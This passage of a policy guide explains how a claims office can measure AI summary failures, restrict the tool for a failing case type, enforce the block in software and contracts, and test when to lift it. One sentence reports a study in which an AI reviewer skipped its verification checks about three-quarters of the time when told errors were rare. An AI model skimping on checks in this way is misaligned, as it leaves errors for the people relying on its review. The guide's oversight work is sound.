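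(0.75 × 4%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 8%

(0.50 × 4%) + (0.50 × 20%) = 12%

The office can detect this by calculating what the new results would have been with the old mix of interviews. Here that gives 8%, so the change in mix explains the whole increase. Unrecorded differences are harder to deal with because the office can adjust only for features in its files. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, poor adjustment for differences between patients made it more than 30% harder, on average, to identify the truly bad providers.

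Three further checks each change one thing and hold the others still.

| Check | If failures rise, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Reviewers mark old summaries again, without seeing the old marks | Stricter reviewing |
| The current tool summarises old files | A change in the tool |
| The old version of the tool summarises new files | Harder cases |

The second and third checks require the same reviewers to mark old and new summaries in random order, without knowing which is which. A language model can produce a different summary of the same file each time, so the office should run each file more than once. The office also needs a stored set of old files and, for the third check, continued access to the old version. It may have to arrange this access with the supplier before an update removes that version.

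Xu's study of American mortgages shows how a change in cases can be mistaken for a failing model. The models predicted which borrowers would repay their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model can underestimate the number of early repayments while still ranking borrowers as well as before. Xu used separate monitors for the total number of early repayments and for the link between scores and repayments. In data from January 2016 onwards, the monitor for the total raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a regularly updated model and one left unchanged. The main monitor for the link never raised an alarm for either model, though a more sensitive one detected a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018. A bank that monitored only the total might have rebuilt a model that mostly needed a simple adjustment.

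Even if the summaries fail more often because the cases are harder, the claimants still face a 12% failure rate. The cause matters because it determines what might help. If long interviews account for the increase, the office has found a narrower type of case in which the summaries fail, and it can confirm this by reviewing a fresh sample of long interviews.

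## Choosing a restriction that fits the finding

The claims office now has strong evidence that summaries of type E claims, which include an interview through an interpreter, fail more often than the 5% it expects. Its best estimate of the failure rate is 12%. The office has to decide what officials may still do with those summaries, and its options range from adding a warning to switching the tool off everywhere.

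The table gives the extra staff time for type E's 600 claims a year, except in the last row, which covers all 50,000 claims. As before, a summary saves 20 minutes. We assume a second official needs 45 minutes to read a file and reach a view.

| Restriction | What it suits | Extra staff time a year | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Errors that officials would notice if they looked | Almost none | Officials ignore it |
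| Compulsory check against the source | False statements | Up to 200 hours | Officials tick the box without reading |
| Second reviewer | Serious cases that turn on judgement | 450 hours | The second person follows the first |
| Higher score threshold | Too many false flags or matches | Not applicable to summaries | The tool misses more real cases |
| Withholding uncertain outputs | Failures that the tool's confidence predicts | 20 hours for the least certain tenth | The tool is confident and wrong |
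| Withholding all outputs in the case type | Frequent failures in one case type | 200 hours | Officials do no better unaided |
| Suspending the tool | An unknown cause, or failures in many types | 16,700 hours | Other cases lose a tool that works |

The restrictions are listed from mildest to strictest, not by how much staff time they take. A second reviewer takes more than twice as much staff time as withholding the summary.

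### Warnings

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to add but probably achieves very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those experiments, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice.

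The claims office could write a more specific warning, such as "summaries of interpreted interviews fail about one time in eight". Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach more promising, partly because of an experiment that they say improved people's reliance on AI in three domains. The experiment's results are weaker than that. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people sort hotel reviews, satellite images or birds with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 95% of the time on most items but only 40% or 20% of the time on certain groups, and some participants saw a warning on items from those groups.

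People who saw the warnings did better than people with no AI in two of the three tasks. However, the warnings significantly improved accuracy in only one of the six groups they covered, a pair of similar woodpeckers. With the hotel reviews, participants probably couldn't work out the right answer even when they knew the AI was likely to be wrong. A claims official who is warned that one summary in eight is faulty has the same difficulty, because they still don't know which one.

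Warnings about individual cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Serious errors had been deliberately inserted into the advice for three of the cases. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models produced the rating, so this approach needs a way to assess recommendations that is independent of the tool. The advice contained errors in half the cases, a far higher rate than an official would normally encounter.

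Training is no substitute either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received flawed advice still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

### Compulsory checks against the source

Human checking can remove many errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI draft.

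How well a check works depends heavily on the effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that meant extra work. An agency can reduce the effort by linking each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool with such citations on court claims against debtors who had not responded. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by more than 25%.

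A compulsory check makes most sense when reviewers have found mainly false statements, because the official can use citations to check what a summary says. To find an omission, the official has to read the whole interview, which uses up the 20 minutes that the summary saved. If omissions are the main problem, the office might as well withhold the summary, since this takes the same time and lets the official read the interview without a misleading account already in mind.

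Using another AI model for the check doesn't solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error. Eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the pair apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

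People and AI models may also skip checks that seem unlikely to find anything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up individual lines of a company's accounts before passing a draft. When told that 2% of drafts contained errors, it made no checks roughly three-quarters of the time, and it checked more as the stated error rate rose. If people respond similarly, officials should hear the 12% rate for type E rather than the overall rate of 5%.

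*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests randomly auditing officials' responses and looking for approvals made too quickly for a real check. Officials' checks are also a poor remedy for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany followed advice from a discriminatory AI as readily as advice from one designed to be fair.

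### A second reviewer

A second person adds most if they form a view independently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer. Across ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, this was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

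The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly rejected it 80% of the time. Overall, using a tiebreaker was 10.4 points better than giving the advice directly when the AI was right, and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. By those averages, a tiebreaker does worse if the AI is right less than about 53% of the time. An agency considering a second reviewer has usually found a type of case where the AI does badly, so it should check the AI's accuracy on those cases before adding one.

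Using a second reviewer also requires a yes-or-no judgement to compare, which a summary doesn't provide. For summaries, the second official would have to read the full file. If they see the first official's notes, the check is no longer independent, and nurses call it "primed". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* found that few hospital studies recorded whether a double-check was independent. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single-checking. A second reviewer is easiest to justify for a small number of grave decisions in cases that are difficult even without AI.

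### A higher score threshold

If a tool wrongly flags too many people, the agency can raise the score needed for a flag. Suppose a fraud tool flags 400 claims of one type, and investigators confirm fraud in 80. With a higher threshold, it would have flagged 150 of those claims, including 60 of the frauds. The share of correct flags would have doubled from 20% to 40%, and 230 fewer innocent people would have faced an investigation, but the agency would have missed 20 of the frauds it caught.

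An agency can use its existing records to calculate the effect of raising a threshold, because it has already investigated everyone above the new threshold. Those records aren't enough to calculate the effect of lowering it, because nobody has investigated most of the cases below the current threshold.

A new threshold may change little if officials see the score itself. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Moving a threshold from 55 to 60 would probably have had little effect on their decisions, unless the threshold also triggered a formal step such as a supervisor's approval.

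### Withholding uncertain outputs

Selective prediction means letting a tool withhold the outputs it is least sure of. The idea dates back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 failures, a rate of 5%, and the 100 least certain outputs contain 30 of them. If the agency withholds those 100, officials see 900 outputs with 20 failures:

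20 ÷ 900 = 2.2%.

The agency has removed 60% of the failures by giving up 10% of the outputs. At 20 minutes per output, this takes about 33 hours of staff time.

The result depends on whether the least certain outputs are more likely to fail. If confidence had no connection with quality, the 100 withheld outputs would contain about five failures, like any other 100. Officials would see about 45 failures in the remaining 900 outputs, which is still 5%, and the agency would have lost 33 hours without lowering the failure rate.

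A tool can be overconfident and still rank its outputs correctly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that selective prediction needs the right order, not exact probabilities. If the tool reports 99% confidence in its good outputs and 96% in its bad ones, the agency can still withhold the tenth of outputs with the lowest confidence, but a rule to withhold anything below 80% would withhold nothing.

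Overconfidence is common in language models that state their confidence in words, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that raw confidence can become unreliable when the kind of question changes. An agency should therefore test the ranking separately in each case type. This invented example splits the same 1,000 outputs into two groups:

| | Large group | Small group | All |
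|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 38 (4.2%) | 12 (12%) | 50 (5%) |
| Outputs withheld | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Failures among those withheld | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Failure rate among the rest | 1.1% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

The overall rate falls to 2.2% as before, but almost all the benefit goes to the large group. The small group's failure rate was about three times the large group's and is now about ten times. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can happen in practice, and warned that selective prediction can appear to work well if nobody checks accuracy by group.

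Selective prediction is also harder to apply to summaries. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that uncertainty for generative models "remains ill-defined", since there is no agreed way to turn the probabilities of many words into one score. A model's confidence in the words it wrote may also be a poor guide to whether it left out a fact. If type E's failures are mostly omissions, the office should expect selective prediction to catch few of them until a test shows otherwise.

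Such a test needs a sample of outputs that reviewers have already marked. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a cautious way to set the cut-off, using the upper end of a confidence interval for the failure rate instead of the observed rate. For 20 failures in 900, the observed rate is 2.2%, but the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval from the previous section is 3.4%. An agency with a limit of 3% would therefore have to withhold more outputs.

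Withholding some outputs can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make financial decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes gave no advice. Among people who rated their own expertise highly, withholding some advice raised acceptance of later recommendations from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI's advice was always sound, so greater acceptance was harmless. In a claims office, though, experienced officials might also place more trust in bad summaries that were not withheld.

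### Withholding all outputs, or suspending the tool

If the office can't tell which type E summaries are bad, it can withhold all 600. This works for both omissions and false statements, and it doesn't depend on the tool's confidence or on how carefully officials check. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that some UK local authorities have limited AI transcription in high-stakes statutory processes, while others have deployed it more widely.

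Withholding works only if staff have recorded the case type correctly and have no other way to get a summary, which depends partly on how the software enforces the limit. It also removes good summaries, which can do harm if officials struggle without them. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Without AI, the caseworkers answered 49% correctly. Suggestions from chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time raised that score by about eight percentage points, and those from nearly perfect chatbots raised it by 27.

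On the questions that caseworkers found easiest unaided, a wrong suggestion from the tool cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Withholding suggestions is therefore most useful on questions that the tool often gets wrong and staff usually get right by themselves. Participants were asked not to use search engines or other tools, so officials with a policy manual would probably do better without the AI than the participants did.

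Suspending the whole tool is hard to justify unless the office has reason to think the problem affects other types of case too. A short suspension may then be sensible while reviewers check the types with the most cases. They could start with the most recent files if the problem began with a software update.

### The cost rule

Suppose the office compares decisions made with and without the summary, as the previous section recommended. It finds that a missed or mistaken fact affects 12% of type E decisions made with the summary and 6% of those made from the full file. The summary saves 20 minutes, worth £10 at £30 an hour. Withholding it prevents an average of 0.06 failures per claim, so the break-even point is

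£10 ÷ (0.12 − 0.06) = £167.

Withholding the summary would cost the office £6,000 a year in staff time and prevent 36 failures. On cost alone, the office should withhold it if an average failure does more than about £167 of harm.

The result is sensitive to the failure rate, which the office knows only roughly. The 95% interval for type E ran from 8.2% to 17.2%. If the unaided rate is 6%, the break-even harm is about £455 at the low end of that interval and £89 at the high end.

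The same calculation works for milder restrictions. Suppose a compulsory check takes 12 minutes, worth £6, and reduces the failure rate to 8%. Doing nothing is cheapest if the average failure does less than £150 of harm, the check is cheapest between £150 and £200, and withholding is cheapest above £200.

An average harm of £167 per failure is low for decisions about someone's income. If 99 failures in 100 did no harm and the other cost a claimant £20,000 in lost benefits, the average would be £200. The office may therefore be able to decide without estimating the harm precisely.

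Some harms have no agreed price, such as a month of wrongful detention or sending a person back to danger, so an agency that picks a figure can pick a low one. The agency also keeps the money saved, while claimants bear the errors. It can fairly reply that the saved hours shorten the queue for everyone, if it uses them that way. For decisions about liberty or safety, it is better to first set a maximum failure rate, such as the rate for officials working without the AI, and then compare costs only among the options that meet it.

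The law may also forbid this trade-off. A US agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, however much time it saves. In Britain, an authority whose tool puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage must justify that disadvantage, and the courts do not accept a wish to save money as sufficient justification alone.

### Acting provisionally on thin evidence

Waiting for strong evidence also carries a risk. Suppose reviewers have found six failures in their first 50 type E files. The running ratio from the previous section is 5.9, well below the 20 that would trigger action. Reaching 20 could take another two months, during which about 100 more claims would go through.

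The office can extend the cost rule to account for how likely a problem is. If an average failure does £500 of harm and the summaries raise failures from 6% to 12%, withholding them prevents £30 of harm per claim and costs £10. If the summaries are no worse than unaided reading, the office loses the £10. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above one in three. If about one case type in five usually turns out to have a real problem, a ratio of 5.9 raises the chance to roughly 60%, so the office should restrict now.

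The reasoning supports a temporary limit, because withholding summaries for 100 claims adds only about 33 hours of work and is easy to reverse. Once the EU's duty to suspend a risky system starts to apply, it will not require a deployer to wait for proof either.

A provisional restriction can cut off the evidence needed to decide whether to keep it. The office should therefore keep producing the summaries for reviewers to mark, without showing them to the officials who decide cases. This is called shadow running. The office should also set an end date and name the person who must then confirm or lift the restriction. But if it acts on every early signal, many restrictions will prove unnecessary and staff may stop taking them seriously.

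### Restricting by a protected characteristic

Sometimes the people in the group with the high failure rate share a race, sex or disability. Withholding the tool from their cases could protect them, but it also means handling their cases differently because of that characteristic. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination, and a good motive is generally no defence.

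The choice of restriction depends largely on whether it would leave people worse off. Requiring officials to read a claimant's full interview instead of a faulty summary arguably improves how the claimant is treated, but if it adds three months to the wait, the claimant has a real grievance. Leaving the tool in place would also disadvantage some people, since one group would continue to bear more of the errors.

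It is usually safest to restrict use of the software by the feature that causes the failure. If summaries are worse for claimants of one nationality because the software transcribes their language poorly, the office can withhold summaries of all interviews with poor transcripts. This treats claimants with equally bad transcripts alike and protects those of other nationalities who have the same problem. The rule might still mainly affect one ethnic group, so the office would have to be ready to justify it, but preventing wrong decisions is a much stronger reason than saving money.

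Some failures can't be separated from the characteristic in this way. If a face-matching tool produces more false matches for Black women, the agency can raise the match threshold for everyone. This avoids treating people differently by race and sex, but it causes more missed matches across the whole population. An agency that can't accept more missed matches should ask whether it can justify using the tool at all, and should take legal advice before setting separate thresholds by race.

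### Reopening past cases

A restriction protects only people whose claims officials have yet to decide. If the tool ran for 18 months before the office restricted it, officials will already have decided about 900 type E claims. At a 12% failure rate, 108 of those decisions rest on a missed or mistaken fact, 54 more than if officials had worked from the full file.

Few of those claimants will find the error themselves, and those who do may find it after the deadline for an appeal has passed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that some failures of AI in administration cause harm that procedural safeguards cannot prevent. A right of appeal, for example, cannot protect claimants who don't know they need it. Only the office can identify the affected group, so it has a strong reason to look for these cases itself.

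The office should start with refusals and reduced awards. If officials refused 300 of the 900 claims, rereading them at 45 minutes each would take 225 hours. About 36 of the refusals would have had a faulty summary, assuming failures were as common among refusals as among other claims, and some of those 36 would still be correct. The new reader should work from the full file, without seeing the summary or the first official's reasoning, so that neither influences the second decision. If the group were much larger, the office could first reread a random sample to estimate how many decisions would change.

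Wrong approvals are harder to deal with. Correcting them may be lawful, but a family that has spent the money in good faith would then pay for a fault in the agency's software. Where the law allows it, an agency could reasonably correct future payments without reclaiming past ones. Its powers to reopen a closed decision vary by programme and may have time limits, so it should check them as soon as it has the finding.

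The office can do any of this only if it can tell which decisions involved a summary. It needs to store each summary with the case file, along with the tool version and a record of whether the official opened the summary. If it kept only the final decisions, it would have to reread every type E claim from the period, including those where the official never looked at the summary.

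## Making a restriction hold and deciding when to lift it

Suppose the claims office decides to withhold summaries for all type E claims, the ones with an interview through an interpreter. It could use a block, a setting in the case-management software that withholds the AI output for a restricted case type. Emailing officials to tell them not to read the summaries would be less reliable, because anyone with a deadline could still open them with one click.

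### How a block works

When an official asks for a summary, the software reads the claim's case-type field and looks up the current rule for that type. The rule has a version number, so an auditor can later tell which rule applied on a given day. If the rule restricts the type, the software withholds the summary, opens the full file instead and logs the event. An official who still wants the summary needs an exception from a named approver. In simplified code, the rule for type E could look like this:

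```
Rule E-01, version 3. In force 1 March. Review due 1 September.

On any request for the summary of a claim:
    type = claim.case_type
    if type is blank or claim.interpreter_booked:
        type = "E"

    if type is not "E":
        show the summary;  result = "shown"
    else if the claim has an approved, unexpired exception:
        show the summary;  result = "shown by exception"
    else:
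        open the full file;  result = "withheld"

    log time, claim, official, type, rule version,
        tool version, result, approver
```

The software logs every request, including those where it shows the summary, because a log of refusals alone could not reveal a type E summary that was shown despite the restriction.

Some police forces already have a block of this kind. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, drafts incident reports from body-camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, agencies can restrict its use by incident type or charge level. Police Magazine describes default settings that exclude felonies and any incident with an arrest, so that a force can gain experience on minor reports first.

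A block can rely only on information the software records. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) notes that the tool supports only English and advises officers who can translate to do so aloud at the scene. A police force that wanted to exclude incidents involving other languages would have to record the language in a field that the block could read.

### Wrong codes, changed cases and stray copies

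The rule above treats a claim with no code as type E, which is safe but can add a lot of work. If 1% of the 50,000 claims had no code, the office would withhold about 500 extra summaries and do 167 more hours of work, almost as much as the block itself adds. Making the code field compulsory would take less work.

Wrong codes are harder to catch, especially when the person who enters the code wants the output. Just before Draft One writes a draft, the officer selects the incident type, the charge severity and whether there was an arrest. An officer who picked too low a charge, by mistake or to save an hour of typing, might get a draft that the force meant to prevent. The claims rule therefore also checks for an interpreter booking, which a different member of staff makes for a different reason.

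A claim can also change type midway. It may start as an online form (type A) and become type E when the official books an interpreter. The software applies the rule at every request, so it will withhold the summary from then on, but the official may already have read an earlier one. This matters little if that summary covered only the form. But if someone entered the code late and the summary covered the interview, the office should ask a colleague who has not seen the summary to decide the claim. The office can identify these claims from the log.

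Copies are a bigger problem, because a block controls only the software it runs in. An official might have pasted a summary into the case notes, where the next reader will find it. Many police forces copy text from Axon's Draft One into a separate records system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, investigated the product and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written. EFF also found that agencies had no built-in way to isolate reports containing AI text, though they could add a searchable keyword themselves. Axon's May 2026 guide lists a retention report for original AI drafts, so agencies may now be able to keep the drafts to compare with the finished reports.

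The claims office can avoid most of this by storing each summary in one place and having other systems link to it. When a restriction begins, the office should search the case notes of undecided type E claims for passages that match a stored summary.

Supplier updates can break a block too. An update might add a button for asking questions about a file, which an official could use to get much the same summary. After each update, someone should open a dummy type E claim and try every route to a summary. The office should also repeat its quality tests, because a new version may fail on a type of claim that was fine before.

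### Checking that staff comply

The simplest check compares the log with a record that the officials don't control. Suppose interpreters invoice for 50 interviews in April. For those 50 claims, the log contains 41 withheld summaries, three exceptions and six summaries shown as usual. In those six cases, officials phoned an interpreter without making a booking and left the claim coded as type D. The block failed in 12% of the cases it was meant to cover, although every entry in the log looks correct.

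Invoices won't show when a relative interpreted at an interview. The office already reviews 200 type D files a year, so its reviewers can note any that belonged in type E.

Monthly counts of each claim type can also reveal recoding. An official who recodes a claim from E to D gets the summary back and saves 20 minutes. Suppose type E falls from its usual 50 claims a month to 35, while type D rises from 200 to 215. The rise in type D is well within normal variation. The fall in type E has only about a 2% chance of happening by luck in any one month, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is nearly 20%. If type E stays at 35 for three months, the chance of that happening by luck is below one in 10,000. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as fewer claimants needing an interpreter, and the invoices would show whether fewer interpreters were used.

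The office should review exceptions separately. If approvers grant 30 in six months, the office can read all of them, and at a 12% failure rate it should expect three or four bad summaries. It should also check who approved each exception and why. If one manager approved 28 of the 30 and gave "urgent" as the reason each time, that manager's team is in effect working without the restriction.

### What makes a restriction binding

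A block works only until someone with access to the settings turns it off. How hard that is depends on the authority behind it.

| Source | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal instruction | Managers, through supervision and discipline | The manager who issued it, or anyone senior |
| Condition of authorisation | The official or board that approved the tool, by withdrawing approval | The same official or board, in a new decision |
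| Procurement contract | The agency and the supplier, against each other | Both parties, by amendment; the agency, by not enforcing it |
| Published policy | Auditors, legislators and the press, by pressure; sometimes courts | The agency, by publishing a new version |
| Court order | The court, usually at the request of whoever won it | The court, or a higher one on appeal |
| Statute | Courts, regulators or affected people, as the act provides | The legislature |

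An internal instruction is the quickest to issue and the easiest to reverse, as British police leaders showed when they dropped a stricter face-matching threshold. A condition of authorisation is stronger because it ties the restriction to permission to use the tool. If the claims office's approval reads "except type E, with the block active", turning off the block makes every use of the tool unauthorised, not just its use on the 600 claims.

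Publishing the restriction lets outsiders notice when it disappears. British courts generally expect an authority to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. In the United States, a policy document is less useful to people affected by a decision, because OMB's memorandum gives them no right to enforce it.

A court order is hard for an agency to ignore, but courts rarely design restrictions for individual case types. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal declared that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully and left the force to work out how to use it lawfully. A statute is the hardest restriction to undo, though sometimes only slightly harder than the others. New York's legislators began amending the LOADinG Act within months after it became law.

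For a finding like the one on type E, the office would do well to issue an instruction the same day, write the restriction into the tool's authorisation soon afterwards and then publish it. The instruction lets the office act quickly, and the later steps make it difficult to reverse the restriction quietly.

### Contract terms on performance and suspension

An agency can normally stop reading summaries without its supplier's permission, but it needs the contract to get the supplier to do things such as build the block, provide logs, give warning of updates and keep the old version available for testing.

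*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was a draft contract clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys technology for many federal agencies. The March draft let the government run its own automated tests on the live system at any time and suspend use until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

Suppliers objected to much of the draft, and GSA changed it twice. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell, 2026), a law firm's summary of the June version, describes one concession. A supplier whose contract was ended for breaching the clause's rules on unbiased AI would owe the costs of removing the system only if it had received written notice and failed to fix the problem. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version, effective from 19 October 2026, caps those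 costs at 25% of the affected order. But the final version also broadened the power to suspend, so that the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", with no mention of performance problems.

The final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause covers only large language models and products in which they are a material feature, whereas the March draft covered AI systems in general. An agency that buys a conventional fraud-scoring or face-matching tool would have to negotiate similar rights itself.

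The supplier must also report, within seven days, any change that materially worsens the model's performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the supplier identified the change. The claims office decides about 960 claims a week, so many people could receive decisions based on worse summaries before the notice arrived. A supplier that never tests interpreted interviews may not notice the deterioration at all.

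*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues that notice is of little use unless the buyer can test the replacement, and credits the GSA clause with providing both. The March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer access to a new model before withdrawing the old one, with 30 days of access for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Fifteen days is enough if the office has prepared. For example, if it keeps 200 old files for which reviewers have already listed the important facts, checking new summaries against those lists at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

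European terms put more emphasis on audits. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let the agency audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The agency can set a reasonable deadline for fixing defects, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The clauses also require the supplier to provide automatic logs and a "stop" button or similar procedure. A supplier that has reason to think the system breaches the clauses must correct the system immediately.

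These clauses contain no express right to suspend the system for poor performance, so an agency should add one. "Substantial modification" excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its original assessment, so the agency may not get an extra audit after a routine model update.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the model clauses because, by design, they place no substantive limits on how AI is developed or used. The annex on accuracy, for example, contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A careless buyer could leave it vague or copy an overall figure from the supplier's brochure. The claims office could instead use the annex to require that summaries fail in no more than 5% of claims in each of its five types, which would make the result for type E a breach of contract.

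The Australian government published model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, according to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a note from the government's lawyers. Under these clauses, sellers who help an agency develop an AI tool must include a "circuit breaker" that can interrupt or stop the system immediately, according to the law firm JWS (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's later *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* also has clauses on monitoring, logging and a "cure plan" for performance problems. Buyers of an off-the-shelf product must monitor any refinements they make.

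The American right to suspend, the European stop button and the Australian circuit breaker all apply to the whole system. A buyer that wants to be able to switch the system off for one type of case has to write that into the specification, preferably before signing the contract, while suppliers are still competing for the work.

### Shadow running

Once the block is active, officials no longer see type E summaries, so nobody will notice if a new version fixes them. Shadow running solves this by letting reviewers mark summaries that officials can't see.

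During shadow running, officials decide type E claims from the full file, so reviewers can also check how often those decisions rest on a missed or mistaken fact. This gives an up-to-date estimate of how well officials do without the tool. But shadow running can't show how officials would use the repaired summaries, or how many of the remaining errors they would catch.

It also has drawbacks. The supplier may charge for each summary, and the office keeps processing sensitive interviews without any benefit to the claimants. Running the tool on a random sample reduces both problems, but the sample must be large enough for the test that follows.

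When the supplier delivers a repair, the office can first try it on the 24 type E files that failed review. If the new summaries still leave out the same facts, no further testing is needed. If they pass, that is only weak evidence that the repair works, because the supplier may have used those files to make it. To find out whether it works, the office needs to test it on files the supplier has never seen.

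### How many reviews justify lifting the block

The office could require 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen summaries would all pass is

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%.

The tool meets the standard if 59 reviews find no failures. A test that allows one failed summary needs 93 reviews. The office has to choose between these tests in advance, because extending the first test to 93 reviews after a failure would give a bad tool a second chance to pass.

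The 59-review test takes little work, but a good tool could easily fail it. If the repair had cut the true failure rate to 2%, the chance of passing would be only 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. A test with a larger sample can allow a few failures, which gives a good tool a better chance of passing while keeping the chance at no more than 5% for a tool that fails 5% of the time.

| Reviews | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | Months of type E claims needed | Reviewer hours |
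|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 1.2 | 44 |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 1.9 | 70 |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 3.1 | 115 |
| 234 | 6 | 81% | 4.7 | 176 |

Assuming each file takes 45 minutes, the block adds 200 hours of work a year. If the tool passed, lifting the block would within a year save the hours spent on even the largest test.

An office that uses the small test will be tempted to repeat it if the tool fails. Type E produces enough claims for ten 59-claim tests a year, and a tool with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 39% chance of passing at least one of them. The running ratio described earlier avoids this problem if the office reverses it to compare a 2% rate with a 5% rate. Each review the tool passes multiplies the ratio by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, and each one it fails multiplies it by 0.4. The office lifts the block if the ratio reaches 20, which takes 97 reviews if none fail and about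 247 on average at a true rate of 2%. The chance of ever lifting the block wrongly stays below 5%, even if the office checks the ratio after every review.

All of these tests hold type E to a higher standard than types A to D. Summaries of those types fail about 5% of the time, so they would almost certainly not pass either, yet officials use them every day. The office might reasonably require only that type E's failure rate be below 10%, the rate it called intolerable. To test this, it could review 191 files and allow up to 12 failures. If the tool's failure rate on type E had fallen to 5%, the same as for the other types, it would pass about 84% of the time.

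The stricter standard makes sense if officials working alone miss fewer than 5% of the important facts, since poorer summaries might then make their decisions worse. If officials miss 6%, as in the earlier cost example, the stricter standard could block a tool that does no worse than they do. The office should choose the standard when it imposes the block, before anyone has repaired the tool and has a reason to defend it.

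### Expiry dates and the burden of proof

Every restriction needs a review date, and the most important decision is what happens if nobody reviews it by then. If the restriction expires automatically, the summaries come back even though nobody has shown that they improved. If it continues automatically, officials may go on reading long interviews for years after the supplier fixed the fault.

Whether a restriction should expire by default depends on the evidence behind it. A provisional block, based on perhaps six failures in 50 files, can reasonably expire after three months unless the office confirms it, because the agency acted before it had proof. After a full finding, such as 24 failures in 200, whoever wants the summaries back should have to show that the block is no longer needed. On the figures used earlier, keeping the block for a year after it stops being necessary costs about £6,000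 in staff time. Lifting it for a year while the fault remains would lead to about 36 more decisions based on a missed or mistaken fact, and claimants would bear the consequences.

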